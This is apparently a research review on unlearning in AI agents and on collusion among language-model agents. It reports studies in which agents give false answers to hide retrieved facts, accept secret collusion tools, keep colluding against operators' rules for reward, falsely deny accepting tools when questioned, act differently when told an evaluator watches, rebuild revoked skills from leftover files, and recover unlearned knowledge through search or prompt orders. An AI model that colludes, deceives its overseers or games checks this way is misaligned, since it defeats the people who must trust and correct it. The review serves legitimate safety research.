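Part of the reason is that the agent had instructions to use tools when unsure. A model that has forgotten an answer is more likely to be unsure, and therefore to look the answer up. Chen and colleagues found that unlearning generally increased tool use on the forgotten subjects.

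One of their transcripts suggests that a search can also bring out knowledge that is still in the weights. When asked where Stephen King was born, the unlearned model without tools gave Robert Louis Stevenson's birthplace. With tools, it ran a search, reported that the search had found nothing specific, and then correctly answered Portland, Maine, citing general knowledge. The higher scores may therefore come from both looking things up and remembering them. The agent format alone explains little of the increase, because the unlearned model scored only 45.8 in the same format with the tools switched off.

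### Penalising the attempt

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, agentic tool unlearning (ATU), has two stages. The first is ordinary unlearning, with a method such as NPO. The second is reinforcement learning in simulated environments that contain search tools. The model makes four attempts at each question, and another language model reads the whole trajectory and scores it. For questions about a forgotten subject, the scores are:

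| Reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| +1.0 | Refused, or gave an uninformative answer |
| +0.3 | Gave an ambiguous answer that did not clearly reveal the fact |
| −0.5 | Went looking for the fact, but exposed no answer |
| −1.0 | Brought information about the subject into the trajectory |
| −2.0 | Revealed or paraphrased the fact in its final answer |

The agent loses half a point for a search that finds nothing. If only the final answer counted, the agent could search freely and decide afterwards whether to use the result.

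GRPO turns these rewards into advantages by comparing the four attempts. Suppose one attempt refuses, one searches and finds nothing, one finds the fact but does not reveal it, and one reveals it. Their rewards are 1, −0.5, −1 and −2, and their advantages are about +1.50, +0.12, −0.35 and −1.27. The failed search gets a slightly positive advantage because its reward is above the group's average. Training discourages it only when the other attempts score higher on average. A group with equal rewards provides no training signal, so Chen and colleagues tried to include at least two safe answers in every group in the experiments on famous people.

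A separate scale covers questions the model should still answer, with +1 for a correct and helpful answer and −1 for a needless refusal. These questions include 80 tasks with harmless tools, such as a calendar, so that the model cannot do well by avoiding all tools.

The table shows how much of each forgotten subject came through in the answers, with NPO as the first stage. (The Harry Potter rows use that benchmark's own measure of remembered facts.)

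| Subject and model | Original, no tools | After stage 1, no tools | After stage 1, with tools | After stage 2, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| Famous people, Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.3 | 35.1 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
| Famous people, Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

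The second stage undid most of the recovery through tools in four of the five rows, and less than half in the last. The effect also held when Chen and colleagues swapped several of the search tools for others of the same type. The first row's final score was then 46.7 instead of 47.5. However, the same model's score on related subjects that it should have kept fell from 60.6 to 55.8.

### Restraint and its limits

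The second stage trains restraint and removes almost no knowledge. With the tools switched off, Qwen-3-4B scored 45.8 after the first stage and 45.1 after the second, so it could still answer about as much from its weights. The facts were also still online, but the agent had learned to look for them less often and to repeat less of what it found. Its tool use on forgotten subjects fell only from 76.6% of questions to 63.6%. Its score with the tools on fell much more, so the agent must exercise much of its restraint after searching.

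Chen and colleagues tested this restraint by adding orders to the prompt, each of which made the agent use its tools every time. Ordering the agent to retrieve information before answering raised the score from 47.5 to 59.6, and ordering it to copy the tool's exact output raised the score to 57.7. Two other orders lowered the score slightly. The model that had gone through only the first stage reached 89.9 under the worst order. ATU therefore helps even against a determined user, but a sentence in the prompt can undo part of its effect. The researchers never offered the agent a larger reward for the answer, which would have tested an incentive more directly.

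The agent can also show this restraint by giving a false answer. In another transcript, it was asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, which is by H. P. Lovecraft. After the second stage, the agent searched a film database, which returned a title containing Lovecraft's name. It then answered Ramsey Campbell and added that external knowledge confirmed this. None of the rewards for forgotten subjects penalises a falsehood, so this training might teach a model to lie about what it has found, which is much the same habit that Tang and Khanna were trying to remove.

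### Acting on a preference without mentioning it

Chen and colleagues score an agent's written output, but forgotten information can also affect its actions. A trading agent might delete a merger tip but keep a note to buy that company's shares on Monday. It would then make the same trade, even though the note doesn't mention the merger.

The clearest test of this is in *Forgetting Without Restarting*. An agent learned a user preference that ruled out one of two nearly equivalent providers. The user then revoked the preference, and the agent had to choose a provider. The experiment used 30 such episodes, each with the providers listed in both orders. An agent that had never seen the preference chose the provider that the preference allowed in 32% of cases, so an agent that had successfully forgotten the preference should choose that provider about as often.

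The agent still avoided the excluded provider in 100% of cases after each of three common remedies, which were deleting the stored record, telling the agent to forget, and stripping the exact words from the transcript. Removing the original message but keeping the agent's own later notes left the rate at 80%. The agent did not mention the revoked reason in any of these cases.

That silence is weak evidence of forgetting, because an agent that had made no attempt to forget also never mentioned the reason. It could choose a provider without explaining why. A developer who checked only for leaked text would have given all of these agents a perfect score.

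Deleting the record failed because the agent had already paraphrased the preference in summaries and plans by the time the user revoked it. Stripping words from the transcript worked when the experimenters added the excluded provider's name to the list of forbidden words, which lowered the rate to 35%. But this requires knowing in advance which words reveal the preference and removing them from every note.

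Besides the notes, the forgotten item can influence the model through the KV cache, where the model stores intermediate results for text it has already read to save time. In a separate test of leaked text, removing only the item's own cache entries still let it leak in up to 93% of episodes. The model had computed later entries while attending to the item, so they also contained information about it.

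Replay, which reruns the session without the preference from the step where it arrived, avoids the problem of finding every trace. The agent writes new summaries and plans without having seen the preference, so there is nothing left to strip out. If the session has $T$ steps and the item arrived at step $\tau$, replay recomputes

$$T - \tau + 1$$

steps, or six if the preference arrived at step 15 of 20. The paper proves that no exact method can always manage with fewer, because each later step may depend on everything before it. After replay, the agent chose the other provider in 32% of cases, exactly as it did after a complete restart. In the paper's main tests, replay recomputed an average of 133 tokens, against 1,235 for a restart.

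Replay works only if the later inputs would have been the same without the forgotten item. That holds for recorded tool results, but a user might have written different messages if the agent had answered differently. Replay also can't unsend an email the agent has sent, and it doesn't change the weights.

### Material that flows between memory and weights

If a developer removes information from only an agent's weights or only its memory, the remaining copy can restore the deleted one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this backflow in *Agentic Unlearning*. A model that has unlearned a patient's diagnosis may retrieve it from old notes, use it in an answer and write it into new notes. If the developer later trains the model on those notes, the diagnosis returns to the weights. A model that still remembers the diagnosis can also write it back into memory after someone has deleted it there.

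The method cleans the memory first, so that the deleted material isn't in the prompt while the weights change. It puts the target records on a blocklist so that the search function doesn't return them. It then uses a graph that tracks which records each summary or other note came from, and deletes the notes that came only from target records, keeping any that also draw on retained records.

Shared summaries preserve useful information, but they can also contain a paraphrase of what the user wanted deleted. Xu and colleagues describe an audit that planted invented secrets in 50 conversation histories. Deleting the original records but not the summaries left about a fifth of the secrets recoverable from the part of memory that leaked most. Writing new summaries reduced the share to about a tenth, and deleting both the records and everything derived from them reduced it to zero.

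For the weights, Wang and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_R}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_F}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The first term preserves correct answers on the retain set $\mathcal{D}_R$. The second pulls the model's predictions on the forget set $\mathcal{D}_F$ towards those of $p_0$, an untrained network with random weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Unlike NPO, this loss specifies that uncertainty should replace the old answer.

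The test used an 8-billion-parameter medical model with 2,000 stored memories. The model had to forget 100 exam questions. The last column shows how well an attacker could tell whether a question had been in the training data, where 0.5 is chance.

| Version | Accuracy on forgotten questions (%) | Accuracy on new questions (%) | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3 | 91.0 | 0.637 |
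| Only the memory cleaned | 85.7 | 88.3 | 0.621 |
| Only the weights edited | 74.3 | 91.0 | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0 | 92.5 | 0.552 |

Cleaning the memory as well as the weights gave the best privacy score, but it lowered accuracy on the forgotten questions by only about one point more than editing the weights alone. The 73% accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a model that had never seen those questions would probably get about 90% of them right from general medical knowledge, as it does with new questions. The edited model therefore does worse on them than the ideal, a model retrained without them, but it still answers most of them correctly.

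The evidence for backflow is limited. In a six-turn test, the agent's memory search stopped returning the deleted item but still found the retained one. The test doesn't cover weeks of use and repeated training, when backflow would matter most.

### Rebuilding a skill from leftovers

Some of an agent's skills exist as files, such as a script, a tool description and an entry in a registry of available tools. A company can revoke a skill by deleting the registry entry, but old transcripts, archives and drafts may contain enough to rebuild it. Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVION*, tested whether agents could rebuild revoked skills this way, without changing any weights. They counted an attempt as successful only if it had a concrete effect in the test environment, such as a saved helper script or a new registry entry, and not if the agent only described the old skill.

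Without a defence, all 88 attempts succeeded. Each test case included a workable path from the leftovers to the skill, so the result shows only that the leftovers were sufficient, not how often an agent would take such a path unprompted.

Their defence first removes leftovers from the registry, memory, files and transcripts. It then tracks material derived from the revoked skill and intervenes when the agent tries to save it or make it usable again. The reported success rate fell to 11.4% (10 of 88), which probably overstates the protection. The published rates work out to 13 blocked cases and 73 flagged ones out of 160, and the system let flagged actions continue. Unless the clean-up stopped most of the other attempts, the benchmark seems to have counted flagged attempts as failures.

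### Testing the parts and the whole

The three routes can also interact, so testing any one of them alone is a poor guide to the complete agent. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a persistent memory and an offline copy of a small web to the benchmark of 200 invented authors. They used three unlearning methods on each of two 8-billion-parameter models to make them forget ten of the invented authors, then measured how much the wording of the models' answers overlapped with that of the correct answers.

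Adding memory raised the score on the forgotten authors in five of the six cases. The largest change was in a version of Qwen3-8B edited with gradient ascent and a penalty for drifting from the original model. On its own, this version seemed to have forgotten most, scoring 16.8, against 43.6 before the edit. With memory and search, it scored 36.9, the highest of the three edited versions of Qwen3-8B. Its score on the retained authors rose from 19.1 to 63.0, so the edit had also suppressed much that the model was meant to keep.

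Search alone had the opposite effect to what Chen and colleagues found. It lowered the average score on the forgotten authors from 29.7 to 12.9, but it also halved the score on the retained authors, and Qwen3-8B often returned an empty answer. These agents were bad at using the tool, so their low scores are weak evidence of forgetting.

The source of the recovered answers is also unclear. Lin and colleagues state that neither the memory nor the web pages contained the forgotten authors, but they also describe building the web pages from the profiles of all 200 authors. If the forgotten authors were absent, the extra context must have helped the model draw on what remained in its weights or phrase its guesses more suitably. Whether or not they were present, testing the weights alone gave the wrong ranking.

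### The price of a few more steps

Unlearning can leave an agent unable to do something, or it can leave the agent needing a few more steps to do it. The difference matters little in a test that stops at the first answer, but a great deal when the harmful act still pays. Suppose the act earns a reward $R$, recovering the missing knowledge takes $k$ extra steps at a cost of $c$ each, and the recovery succeeds with probability $q$. The attempt is worthwhile whenever

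$$qR > kc$$

If the harmful act earns a reward of 100, each search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the agent succeeds half the time, the agent gains on average from trying to recover the capability as long as it needs fewer than 500 searches. An edit that makes it search ten times barely reduces that gain. ATU's second stage penalizes searching, but only during training. After deployment, the agent's owner may well reward the result without penalizing the steps, and any later training on results would then reinforce the searches that succeeded.

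An agent is unable to act only if $q$ is close to zero in its whole environment, not only in its weights. An agent that has forgotten how to grow a pathogen must also have no document, colleague or experiment to learn from. Chen and colleagues chose subjects that are close to the worst case, since few things are easier to look up than Harry Potter. Unlearning should work better for knowledge that is scarce online, or for laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text.

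Extra steps also offer some protection. A search appears in a log, where a monitor can catch it, whereas an answer from the model's weights leaves no trace of its source. The agent can also fail at each step. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes ten extra steps only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes them about 90% of the time, so this protection weakens as agents become more reliable. An agent that fails can also usually try again, which weakens the protection further.

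## Collusion when the offer or the reward keeps returning

Collusion, in which agents jointly break a rule or harm others for mutual gain, is the clearest case of an incentive that remains, because the gain is available again each time the agents meet. For example, a seller sets prices against the same rivals every day, and two agents may check each other's work on every job. Each round gives the agents another chance to return to an old habit, and they can see from earlier rounds which behaviour is rewarded.

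A literature search found no experiment that used unlearning to remove collusion from agents in a repeated game and then let them keep playing for the same reward. The closest work is by Wu and colleagues, who edited habits out of the weights of small neural networks but did not then let the networks learn from reward again. Other researchers have left the weights alone and instead changed the offer, the reward, the agents' memory or their instructions.

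### An offer to cheat

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents would accept a means of colluding. They offered a secret tool to one of four players in a game, who could refuse it without penalty. If the player accepted, it named a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. One tool was a private message channel, and the other gave both partners secret advice on how to play. In the standard offer, the researchers told the player that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players.

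One of the games, Liar's Bar, is a bluffing card game. A player places one to three cards face down and claims they match the round's target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. Two players who agree never to challenge each other can therefore bluff more safely. In the other game, Cleanup, players collect apples from an orchard that stops producing when a nearby river becomes too polluted, but cleaning the river earns nothing directly. Players can also freeze a neighbour for five steps, so a pair can spare each other and freeze everyone else.

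Ten of the 12 models in the main test accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the four smallest accepted all 4,000 offers. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged that the tool was unfair and took it anyway. The other two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. A single refuser could block many alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret advice but picked Claude as its partner in 97% of cases, so only 3% of its offers led to a working alliance.

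Zeng and Rudzicz then let four small models play with access to the tools. In Liar's Bar, each run lasted 50 games and the tools became available at game 20. With the private channel, the colluding pair challenged 31% of the time, down from 98%, and its average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. In about three quarters of their messages, the pair promised not to challenge each other.

The paper also reports that the other two players lost out in Liar's Bar, but its evidence is weak. They averaged 3.06 points once the private channel was in use, compared with 3.89 in the same games of a run without tools. However, they had averaged only 2.99 before the channel was introduced, so the gap already existed.

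In Cleanup, by contrast, the excluded players' average score fell from 5.5 to 0.3 after the private channel arrived, while the colluders' score went from 6.8 to 5.9, a change that could be chance. The colluders used the freezing action as often as before, so they had probably just stopped aiming it at each other. These agents colluded both in a game where it tripled their score and in Cleanup, where it earned them nothing extra, so a developer who looked for collusion only where it benefits the agents would miss some of it.

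### What changed the agents' answers

Zeng and Rudzicz trained no models, so they did not test unlearning as a remedy. They varied the wording of the offer, the agents' objective and what the agents believed about being watched. The table shows how often, in per cent, five of the models accepted the private channel under different wordings.

| Model | Standard offer | Neutral wording | Only the "unfair" label removed | Ethical warning added | Ethical warning and possible penalties |
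|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 42 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ethical warning was the most effective remedy, reducing acceptance of each tool to 16% or less in all eight larger models. Adding possible penalties, such as disqualification, usually lowered acceptance further in the small models, but it raised one larger model's acceptance of the secret advice from 0% to 52%.

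The neutral wording still says that the tool is private and exclusive but leaves out the language about unfairness and fighting the other players. It is more realistic because people who want agents to collude have no reason to attach a warning. Under this wording, the two models that had refused everything accepted the private channel, one in 58% of cases and the other in 100%. Claude still refused when only the word "unfair" was removed.

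Accepting a neutrally worded offer isn't clearly misbehaviour, because an agent in a bluffing game might reasonably assume that a private channel is part of the game. Zeng and Rudzicz reply that the tool gives two players an advantage that the others cannot detect and did not agree to. They also offered two harmless tools in the same neutral wording, with equal access for all players. Qwen2.5-72B never accepted either, and Claude accepted one 37% of the time and the other never. Both models accepted the tools that gave a private advantage more often than these, so they weren't simply accepting anything that sounded harmless.

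This complicates unlearning collusion with a forget set. If every example in the set describes the offer as unfair, the edited model may learn to refuse offers described that way, as Claude already did, and accept the rest. The contrast pairs that Tang and Khanna used against deception suggest a remedy. Both offers in a pair could use neutral wording and differ only in whether the other players also get the tool, so that the model would have to respond to the advantage itself.

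Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's to 24%. But GPT-4.1 still accepted every private channel, and acceptance rates did not change for the eight open-weight models in the main group, so for most models the game's own scoring was enough of an incentive.

A further test covered four newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. All four accepted every neutral offer of the private channel. When the prompt added that an outside evaluator could inspect the decision, the two OpenAI models still accepted every time, but Claude Sonnet 5 always refused. Sonnet 5 also always refused when the prompt said the evaluator could *not* inspect the decision. A test that mentions an evaluator could therefore make Sonnet 5 look far less willing to collude than it is.

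Zeng and Rudzicz later asked these models whether they had accepted a tool. In 456 follow-ups about the secret tools, the models falsely denied accepting one 72 times, and in 65 of those cases they had chosen to keep it. Nearly all the denials came when the questioner could see the agent's public statement but not the record. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time in that condition, but it usually denied accepting fair tools too, so it was not only hiding collusion. A test of whether unlearning has stopped collusion should therefore rely on records of what agents did.

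### Ten offers in a row

In Zeng and Rudzicz's tests, repeating the offer of a private channel without new arguments never changed a model's answer. They made the offer ten times per conversation, in 20 conversations with each of four models. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every offer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer.

In another version, each new offer came with a stronger argument against the model's previous choice. The three models that had accepted were told that the tool was unfair, then that other players' scores had dropped by over 80%, and eventually that using it was cheating. GPT-4.1's acceptance fell to 40% by the tenth offer, and once it switched to refusing in a conversation, it never switched back. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 accepted throughout. Claude, which had refused, was told that its opponents were only AI models and that its partner had already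 accepted, but it still refused every time.

Claude's consistency is encouraging because it suggests that repetition alone need not weaken a trained refusal. But every repeated offer called the tool a "secret collusion tool", and Claude refuses offers with such wording anyway. Ten neutrally worded offers would have been a harder test. The offers also followed one another within a conversation, so the agents apparently never saw what accepting would have earned them. An agent in a real market would see its profits after every round.

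### A rule that nobody can follow

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied agents that do see the results. Two agents, Alice and Bob, work through a series of episodes. In each one, both check a short program for bugs, exchange messages about what they found, and accept or reject each other's work. They may accept only if they have seen the partner's complete log, the record of every tool the partner used. The logs are between 2,000 and 24,000 characters long, but the agents get only two rounds of messages, with at most 200 characters per message. Neither agent can send a complete log, so they can follow the rule only by rejecting.

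The reward favours accepting. Each agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the partner's work was actually correct, and another 10 if the partner's verdict on its own work is right. Suppose each agent's work is correct with probability $p$. The expected reward for each agent is then

$$20p \ \text{ if both always accept}, \qquad 20(1-p) \ \text{ if both always reject}$$

With $p = 0.9$, this is 18 points against 2. After each episode, the agents learn whether they earned the reward and why, and they write private notes. They remember the whole history in later episodes.

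Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept. The agents break their operator's rule for a shared gain, but this collusion is mild because the work they accept is usually correct. When GPT-6-Luna played both agents and Bob admitted that his answer might be wrong but asked for a favour, Alice accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. In a separate test, no colluding agent lied to an auditor about whether it had received the log.

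Cahyono calls the experiment's design save-and-branch. A pair plays for reward until its second collusive episode, when Cahyono saves its complete history. He then resumes that history several times, changing one thing each time, and usually lets the pair play five more episodes. Each pair is its own control, so differences between the branches can't come from how the pair began to collude. Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models and ran 1,325 continuations and comparison runs in total.

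The table shows the percentage of episodes that were collusive after each change.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and the agents know | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting without the log | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty with an audit message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
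| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |

### Collusion without the reward

The agents needed the reward to start colluding. Another 45 pairs played ten episodes each without reward, and none of the 450 episodes was collusive. But once a pair had started colluding, stopping the reward had little effect on two of the three models, even when every episode opened with a notice that rewards had ended. One Gemini agent wrote that it was "torn" now that there were no rewards, and then accepted the offer.

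This result may depend on the task. In a small pilot where GPT-6-Luna answered questions from a database, pairs kept colluding in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward stopped without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when they knew it had stopped. Cahyono also studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and slower pairs might stop more easily.

The unexplained penalty may have failed because it was too small. Each acceptance lost an agent 10 points, so two agents that both kept accepting would each earn $20p - 10$, where $p$ is the probability that their work is correct. If $p$ is above 75%, that is still more than the $20(1-p)$ each would earn if both rejected. An agent could gain slightly by rejecting while its partner kept accepting, but it would risk the partner doing the same. The audit message had a larger effect than the penalty alone on all three models, though the change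 was clear and large only for GPT-6-Luna.

Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory, so the newcomer had the same weights but no record of earlier episodes. Without the reward, newcomers never accepted their partners' work, and the pairs stopped colluding. But the remaining agents still accepted the newcomers' work in 73%, 99% and 56% of cases for the three models. With the reward on, newcomers always rejected at first, but many learned to accept. Collusion re-formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with Gemini. When Cahyono replaced both agents, it re-formed in only 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs. DeepSeek pairs colluded again every time, whether Cahyono replaced one agent or both. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion still re-formed in 69 of 90 runs.

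### What the agents remembered

Wiping both agents' memory stopped the collusion in every history, but removing only part of it often failed to. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost the old messages between the agents, but still colluded in 66% of episodes without its private notes. DeepSeek's collusion rate stayed near 100% whichever part Cahyono removed. Gemini's rate fell to 45% without the old messages, and most of the drop came from pairs that had drifted into accepting each other's work. Gemini pairs that had openly agreed to do so still colluded in 22 of 23 episodes, perhaps because they had restated the agreement elsewhere in their records.

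A pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that the memory of being rewarded matters most. After the reward stopped, agents that remembered everything colluded in 72% of the next ten episodes. Agents that remembered only their last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five of those episodes and none of the next five. By then they remembered only unrewarded episodes, so their recent acceptances were not enough to keep them colluding.

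Cahyono took histories from before the pairs had colluded, which contained mostly rejections, and changed the rule so that a summary was enough. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so they were not just repeating the earlier rejections.

Changing the channel immediately ended the misbehaviour Cahyono measured. He told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and made Bob's work faulty for three episodes. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45, 0 of 45 and 2 of 45 cases. Unlike stopping the reward, changing the channel removes the conflict between earning points and following the rule, because an agent that reads the log can see what is wrong, reject the work and earn its points honestly. But the test doesn't show that the agents had become unwilling to accept a summary. The test with Bob's favour suggests that they may never have been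 willing to accept work they could see was faulty.

### Learning from reward without training

Cahyono changed the agents' prompts, memories, partners and message channel but never their weights, so the study did not test unlearning. Its fresh agents still suggest what could happen after ideal unlearning. They had no record of the habit and began by following the rule, yet many started to collude once doing so brought a reward.

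The agents learned quickly. Excluding pairs that took more than ten episodes, the saved pairs reached their second collusive episode after an average of about six episodes for GPT-6-Luna, three for DeepSeek and seven for Gemini. No training took place during these episodes. The agents changed their behaviour after reading the results of earlier episodes in their context, which researchers call in-context learning.

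An edit gives weaker protection against in-context learning than against GRPO. GRPO cannot reinforce an action the agent never tries, but an agent learning in context can reason about actions it has not taken. If Alice rejects correct work, she loses 10 points, reads why, and can work out that accepting would have been rewarded. After its first rewarded acceptance, one fresh Gemini agent wrote that it had adapted instead of "dogmatically rejecting" its partner's work.

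It is also unclear what an edit should remove. Agents with the same weights colluded in nearly every episode or never, depending on what was in their memory. The weights supply a general ability to notice that an approach is failing and try another. A developer would want to keep that ability, because an agent needs it whenever its code fails a test or a customer rejects an offer. If the forget set contained only recorded cases of collusion, the edited agent could probably learn to collude again from the next few rewards.

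A better target might be the tendency to relax an explicit rule after losing reward. The forget set could pair histories in which an agent lost points for obeying a rule and then broke it with histories in which it lost none and kept obeying. The edited model would learn to obey the rule in both cases. This would make it more resistant to reward than it was before it ever colluded.

Some evidence suggests that weights can make this difference. With the reward on, two fresh DeepSeek agents always began colluding within five episodes, while two fresh GPT-6-Luna agents did so in only 2 of 15 runs. The prompts and tasks were alike, so something about GPT-6-Luna made it slower to relax the rule. Nobody has shown that unlearning can produce that resistance, or that the resistance would last over hundreds of rounds.

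Even a small chance of giving in matters when the temptation keeps returning. If an agent breaks the rule with probability $q$ in each round, and the rounds are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ rounds is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.02$, the chance of at least one lapse is 18% over ten rounds and 64% over fifty. Cahyono's agents tended to keep accepting once accepting had been rewarded, rather than going back to obeying, so a short test could greatly underestimate how much an agent would collude over a long deployment.

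### Standing instructions and passing arguments

An instruction in the prompt has an advantage over a warning attached to a single offer because the agent can reread it every round. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested such an instruction in a game where two sellers repeatedly set prices for competing products. The sellers could not message each other, but they could keep prices high by avoiding price wars. When GPT-5-mini played both sellers and was told to value long-run profit, prices settled 57% above the competitive level. When the prompt also told the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, prices fell to 29% below that level.

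The effect is large, but it comes from only five runs per condition. The instruction also seems to have overshot. The sellers charged about as little as sellers told to care only about immediate profit, so they may have been cutting prices whenever possible to avoid any appearance of collusion. Prices that low cost the firm money, which gives it a reason to delete the instruction. Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have little incentive to add one at all.

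In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), warning DeepSeek-V3.1 agents about monitoring reduced collusion less than penalizing them did. With the prompt that led to the highest prices, all seven runs ended above the competitive price. Six still did when the prompt warned the agents that someone was monitoring the market. When a regulator instead deducted a penalty from the profits the agents saw, without explaining it, only three did.

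Garra's unexplained penalty therefore seems to have worked better than Cahyono's. It applied from the first round, before the agents had settled on high prices, and it grew the longer they kept overcharging. Cahyono's penalty was fixed and began after the pairs had started colluding. The timing might explain the difference, but the games and models also differed, and seven runs are too few for a confident conclusion.

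Unlearning would also be hard to test in pricing games. Cahyono tried one in a pilot with GPT-6-Luna and found that fresh agents opened with prices above what a monopolist would charge. An agent that had completely forgotten how to collude might therefore still charge high prices. Cahyono's main game avoids this problem because fresh agents reject until reward trains them to accept.

*Persuaded but Not Aligned* gives more direct evidence of what happens when a corrective influence, here persuasion, ends. The researchers gave agents deceptive goals in Among Us, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest. They then argued for cooperation, and afterwards tested the agents under neutral prompts without the arguments. During the persuasion, 69% of the agents said they accepted the moral argument, but only 46% kept cooperating afterwards.

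Almost all the mismatch came from agents that accepted the argument and then relapsed, as roughly a third of those that accepted it did. When the researchers instead argued for harmful behaviour, what the agents said they accepted accurately predicted what they later did. An agent's agreement to behave well was therefore weaker evidence of its later behaviour than its agreement to behave badly.

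## Further training after a behaviour has been unlearned

Cahyono's agents went back to colluding without any change to their weights. Developers often keep training an agent after an edit to make it better at its job. This training changes the weights again, and the reward may still favour the behaviour the edit removed.

### A disagreement about timing

In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025) argue that developers should remove unwanted tendencies, such as deceptiveness or cruelty, before reinforcement learning begins. Reward can only reinforce what a model already does, so a model that never attempts a hack is never rewarded for one. They expect tendencies to be harder to unlearn than facts, because tendencies are more entangled with general ability, and they acknowledge that some may return anyway. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters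 for AI safety* makes the more general argument that exploration determines which motivations are tested against the reward.

The critic who objected in the comments was almost certainly Roger, because Sondej's reply mentions the critic's paper with Aghyad Deeb. Roger saw two possible aims. One is a model that never tries anything harmful, which ordinary refusal training is already meant to produce. The other is a model that cannot relearn to be harmful. That would require removing some information that relearning depends on, and Roger could not see what that would be. A developer can list the facts about viruses that a model should lose, but any model that understands people will have the concept of a threat. If the information stays, the edit has to prevent further training from finding an easy way to get more reward. Roger wanted to see this demonstrated on password-locked models, which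 show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, so researchers know the ability is still there.

Sondej replied that suppression would be enough if it lasted, but that later changes to a model tend to break its refusals. The goal was protection that withstands low-effort attempts to restore the behaviour, though not every attempt.

Roger also thought "unlearning" was a misleading name for training a model to do less of something. A developer who can recognise harmful attempts can give them negative reward. The algebra supports this, since gradient ascent on the loss is a policy-gradient update with a reward of −1. Sondej agreed about the simple methods, but concluded that better unlearning methods should also work better as penalties.

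Sondej's intended improvement was to make unlearning more selective. In the experiments behind *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France also weakened its knowledge that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. Some apparent forgetting is therefore collateral damage, which training on related facts can repair. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes a weight only when the forgetting update and the retain update would move it in the same direction. The method also uses meta-learning, repeatedly bringing the unwanted ability back during the edit so that it can be removed again. It beat the best earlier method they tested by 40%.

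A later technique lowered one model's accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions from 40% to 28% with very little other damage. Sondej reported that the drop resisted retraining on separate facts. But when Sondej tried to remove a tendency to make threats, fine-tuning brought it back, perhaps a little more slowly than after the baseline method. So the evidence for lasting removal is better for facts than for the tendencies the argument is about.

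Roger also worried that a model might learn to behave only where someone checks. Developers can recognise misbehaviour in some settings and miss it in others, and training against the visible cases may teach the model to tell the two apart. Roger bet that unlearning would prevent this no better than heavy penalties applied before and throughout reward training. Sondej accepted that penalising visible misbehaviour while accidentally rewarding hidden misbehaviour would encourage the model to make this distinction. Sondej hoped that removing the tendency to misbehave beforehand would carry over to the hidden cases, but was very unsure.

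### How long a rare act takes to return

A small calculation shows how much protection a low starting probability gives. It is an illustration and does not describe any real training run. Suppose an agent chooses between a harmful action and an honest one, and a single number $z$, called a logit, sets the probability of the harmful one:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The harmful action earns $D$ more reward on average, and $h$ is the learning rate. The agent's average reward rises by $D$ for each unit of $p$, and $p$ rises by $p(1-p)$ for each unit of $z$, so policy-gradient training moves the logit at the rate

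$$\frac{dz}{dt} = hD\,p(1-p)$$

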